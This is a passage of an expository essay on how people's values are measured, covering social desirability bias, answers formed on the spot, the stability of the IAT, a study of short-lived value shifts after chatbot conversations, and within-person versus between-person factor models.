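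One attitude is therefore a good approximation for politics, but whether it is for race depends on how much error the self-ratings contain. These are attitudes to particular things, whereas a value such as tradition is more abstract. To show that the town's residents have two values, a researcher would need several kinds of indirect measure that agree with each other more than their shared link to self-reports explains. In a new sample, those measures would also have to predict behaviour that the self-reports do not predict.

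### Values worked out on the spot

People may have no settled answer until something prompts them. In 1992, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that people answer survey questions based on whatever considerations come to mind.

Suppose Anna has ten thoughts about the procession, six of them favourable. When asked whether the town should keep it, she recalls three of the ten at random and goes with the majority. She will say yes 67 percent of the time, and if she is asked twice, her answers will match only 56 percent of the time. If a message from her sister then reminds her of three old grievances, seven of her 13 thoughts will be unfavourable and she will say yes 44 percent of the time, though she isn't pretending in either case.

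The balance of Anna's thoughts might still be stable, and the average of many answers would reveal something about it. But every setting makes some thoughts easier to recall than others. Removing the audience would remove the pressure to pretend, but the setting would still affect which thoughts she recalled. Anna could therefore have several sincere answers and no single sincere value.

The task may have the same effect as the setting. Rating tradition from 1 to 6 might make Anna think of her fondness for the customs, while deciding whether to close the bakery for a day makes her think of what they cost. A researcher could estimate each task's reliability by giving residents both tasks twice. Suppose the reliability is 0.7 for the ratings and 0.6 for the decisions, and the two correlate at 0.30. Correcting for random error gives 0.30/√(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.46. If both tasks measured one value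 with only random error, the result would be 1. The lower figure could mean that residents form a separate preference for each task, but a stable bias in either task would also produce it. The first explanation becomes more plausible if harmless changes to a task, such as the order of the options, consistently change which residents appear traditional.

If people form their attitudes from the day's circumstances, two measures taken on the same day should agree much better than measures taken years apart. Schimmack reports data on the racial attitudes of more than 3,000 medical students, measured three times over six years with an IAT and a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. The two measures correlated at 0.19 to 0.20 on the same occasion and 0.17 to 0.19 on different occasions. IAT scores from the first and last occasions correlated at 0.40,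 no less than scores from occasions closer together. Thermometer ratings from the first and last occasions correlated at 0.43.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people wholly improvise their racial attitudes, although the measures could still contain a lot of noise. It doesn't show that the stable part is sincere, since people's social desirability bias was also nearly constant from year to year in the British experiment on question wording. IAT scores also correlate better with later IAT scores than with thermometer ratings. Schimmack attributes this to a stable method effect, but a stable implicit attitude would produce the same pattern.

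### A shift that faded by the next task

Values might be less stable over minutes than over years. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a short conversation changes people's value priorities. In each of three rounds, 200 US adults read somebody's real dilemma, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city. They then wrote advice and filled in a third of Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire. In the second round, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

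The main score was the importance of personal values (such as achievement and stimulation) minus that of social ones (such as benevolence and tradition). In the second round, it rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more in the chatbot groups than in the comparison group. In the third round, with a new dilemma and no chatbot, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08. They shrank partly because the comparison group had also been drifting toward personal values, and all four groups ended with higher scores than they had started with.

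Centring exaggerated part of the change. Centred scores for concern for other people fell mostly because participants gave higher ratings overall, mainly to success and power. The raw scores for this concern fell by no more than 0.20 points. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may have contributed to the change.

A difference that disappears by the next task is unlikely to reflect a lasting change in what people consider important. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying order of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement. A short-lived difference is compatible with one stable value and a temporary disturbance. Zaller and Feldman's view would also predict it, because a conversation brings some considerations to mind and they soon fade. Results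 for individuals would help to decide between these accounts. If there is one stable value, residents should return to their own earlier levels and keep roughly the same order. If they build their answers anew, the order should depend on what each has just been discussing. The experiment shows how group averages moved, which leaves this question open.

The timing of measurement matters for the town either way. If Anna fills in her questionnaire just after a conversation about the bakery's future and her neighbour fills in his on a quiet Sunday, the conversation could account for half a standard deviation of the difference between them. Waiting until the next day might not be enough, because Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to change values, that still had detectable effects four weeks later.

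### Is the wish to look good an error?

The models treat social desirability as a bias to remove. Schwartz and colleagues (1997) instead favoured the reading that people who score high on social desirability mostly do care more about tradition and harmony. If so, correcting for social desirability will remove part of the value being measured.

Suppose residents' wish to look good is unrelated to how much they sincerely value tradition, and both have a variance of 1. Their questionnaire answers load 0.8 on the value and 0.4 on the wish. The researcher gives them a social desirability scale and subtracts the part of their answers that the scale predicts. In one case, the scale loads 0.7 on the wish and zero on the value. In the other, it loads 0.5 on each, because some of its items describe what traditional people really do.

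| Questionnaire answers | Correlation with sincere value | Correlation with wish to look good |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Corrected with a scale that reflects only the wish | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Corrected with a scale that reflects both | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Correcting with the second scale makes the answers a much worse measure of tradition, even though it removes more of the bias and so looks like the better correction. The first scale improves the answers only slightly, so a researcher who doesn't know which kind of scale they have could worsen the measure more than they could improve it.

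Ratings by other people can help to tell the two apart. If residents who score high on the scale also seem more traditional to people who know them well, the scale probably measures something real about them. If the scores correlate only with residents' own descriptions of themselves, they probably reflect a style of answering. For example, if a friend's rating loads 0.5 on the sincere value and zero on the wish, it would correlate at 0.25 with the scale that reflects both and at zero with the other. Friends can also be wrong, because they mostly know what the resident chooses to show them.

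Whether the wish for approval counts as error also depends on which value the researcher wants to measure. Someone who values conformity cares about meeting other people's expectations, and may want their approval as part of that. Anna's concern for her customers' opinion distorts a measure of tradition, but it could be good evidence in a measure of conformity. Removing its effect from the measures of all ten values would make her look more independent than she is.

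### Do people act on the values they report?

If one value lies behind words and actions, the two should be related. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared a 40-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire with choices in more than 100 everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Each dilemma offered four actions, each expressing a different value. Of the 55 US participants, 47 passed the attention checks. The two measures correlated at 0.41, which the researchers call a gap between knowing and acting.

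That figure is weak evidence about individuals. It appears to compare the group's average questionnaire score for each of the ten values with how often the group chose that value. So, like the profile correlations for Reddit posts, it doesn't show whether a person who rates tradition highly chooses it more than others do. The correlation is also very imprecise because it is based on only ten values. If these were independent observations, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.83. The choices were also hypothetical and had no real consequences.

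The study also repeated five dilemmas with the options in a different order, and participants gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time. With four options, people would match that rate if they had a settled answer to 59 percent of the dilemmas and picked at random in the rest. A single choice would therefore be a noisy sign of a person's values even if everyone's values were stable.

A value can be real even if it correlates only weakly with any single act. Suppose each of 20 acts, from attending church to cooking an old recipe, correlates at 0.2 with how much residents sincerely value tradition, and a questionnaire correlates at 0.6 with that same sincere value. If the errors are independent, one act will correlate with the questionnaire at only 0.12. The average of all 20 acts will correlate with the sincere value at 0.67 and with the questionnaire at 0.40.

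A researcher can use this growth as a test, because adding more acts won't steadily improve their agreement with the questionnaire if the acts have no common value behind them. But the test works only with acts that differ in what else they require. Twenty visits to the same church would mostly reflect how easily each person can get there. Similarly, if the acts also depend on free time, with a loading of 0.3, the average of 20 will correlate with the value at only 0.48, and no number of such acts will raise the correlation above 0.55.

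### From the town to one resident

Even if a single factor explains the differences between residents, it may not describe what goes on within any of them. Suppose that 70 percent of residents with a sincere value of 4 join the procession. Each of them might have a 70 percent chance of joining in any year, or 70 percent might always join and 30 percent never. Data from one year can't distinguish these possibilities. The factor model doesn't imply that the same model holds within each person, so this is a separate assumption.

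Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which the structure behind the scores differed from person to person, so that one person's scores depended on one factor and another's on two. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between people extremely well, even when most of the people had some other structure. Research on real people has found similar mismatches. Five factors describe how personalities differ across a population, but when researchers followed individuals over time, the changes within each person often had a different pattern.

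In the town, residents who post warmly about tradition may also tend to write warmly about it in private messages. But Anna may complain about the procession to her sister more during periods when she posts about it a lot. The correlation between posts and messages would then be positive across residents but negative for Anna over time. A researcher who used loadings estimated across residents to interpret her latest burst of posts would see growing attachment, when she may only be tired of the subject.

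Some philosophers of measurement think a cause has to operate within the person. Weinberger made this objection in 2015, and Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. On this view, saying that Anna's sincere value causes her posts means that her posts would change if the value did, and comparing her with her neighbours doesn't show that.

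A researcher could score Anna on all four indicators every week for two years, fit a model to her scores alone, and see whether it resembles the town's. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three possible results. The same structure may hold within people and between them, as it plausibly does for moods. Each person may have a different structure, in which case the town's factor can't explain how any one person changes. Or the variable may be so stable that it produces differences between people but no changes within them.

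A sincere value is probably closest to the last of these. If Anna's value stays the same for two years, her weekly scores contain no information about the loadings. If her four scores still rise and fall together, the cause must be something else, such as her mood, the season or a new priest. The researcher would learn which of these influences to correct for and get a more precise average, but that average would still include the bias from a flattering self-image.
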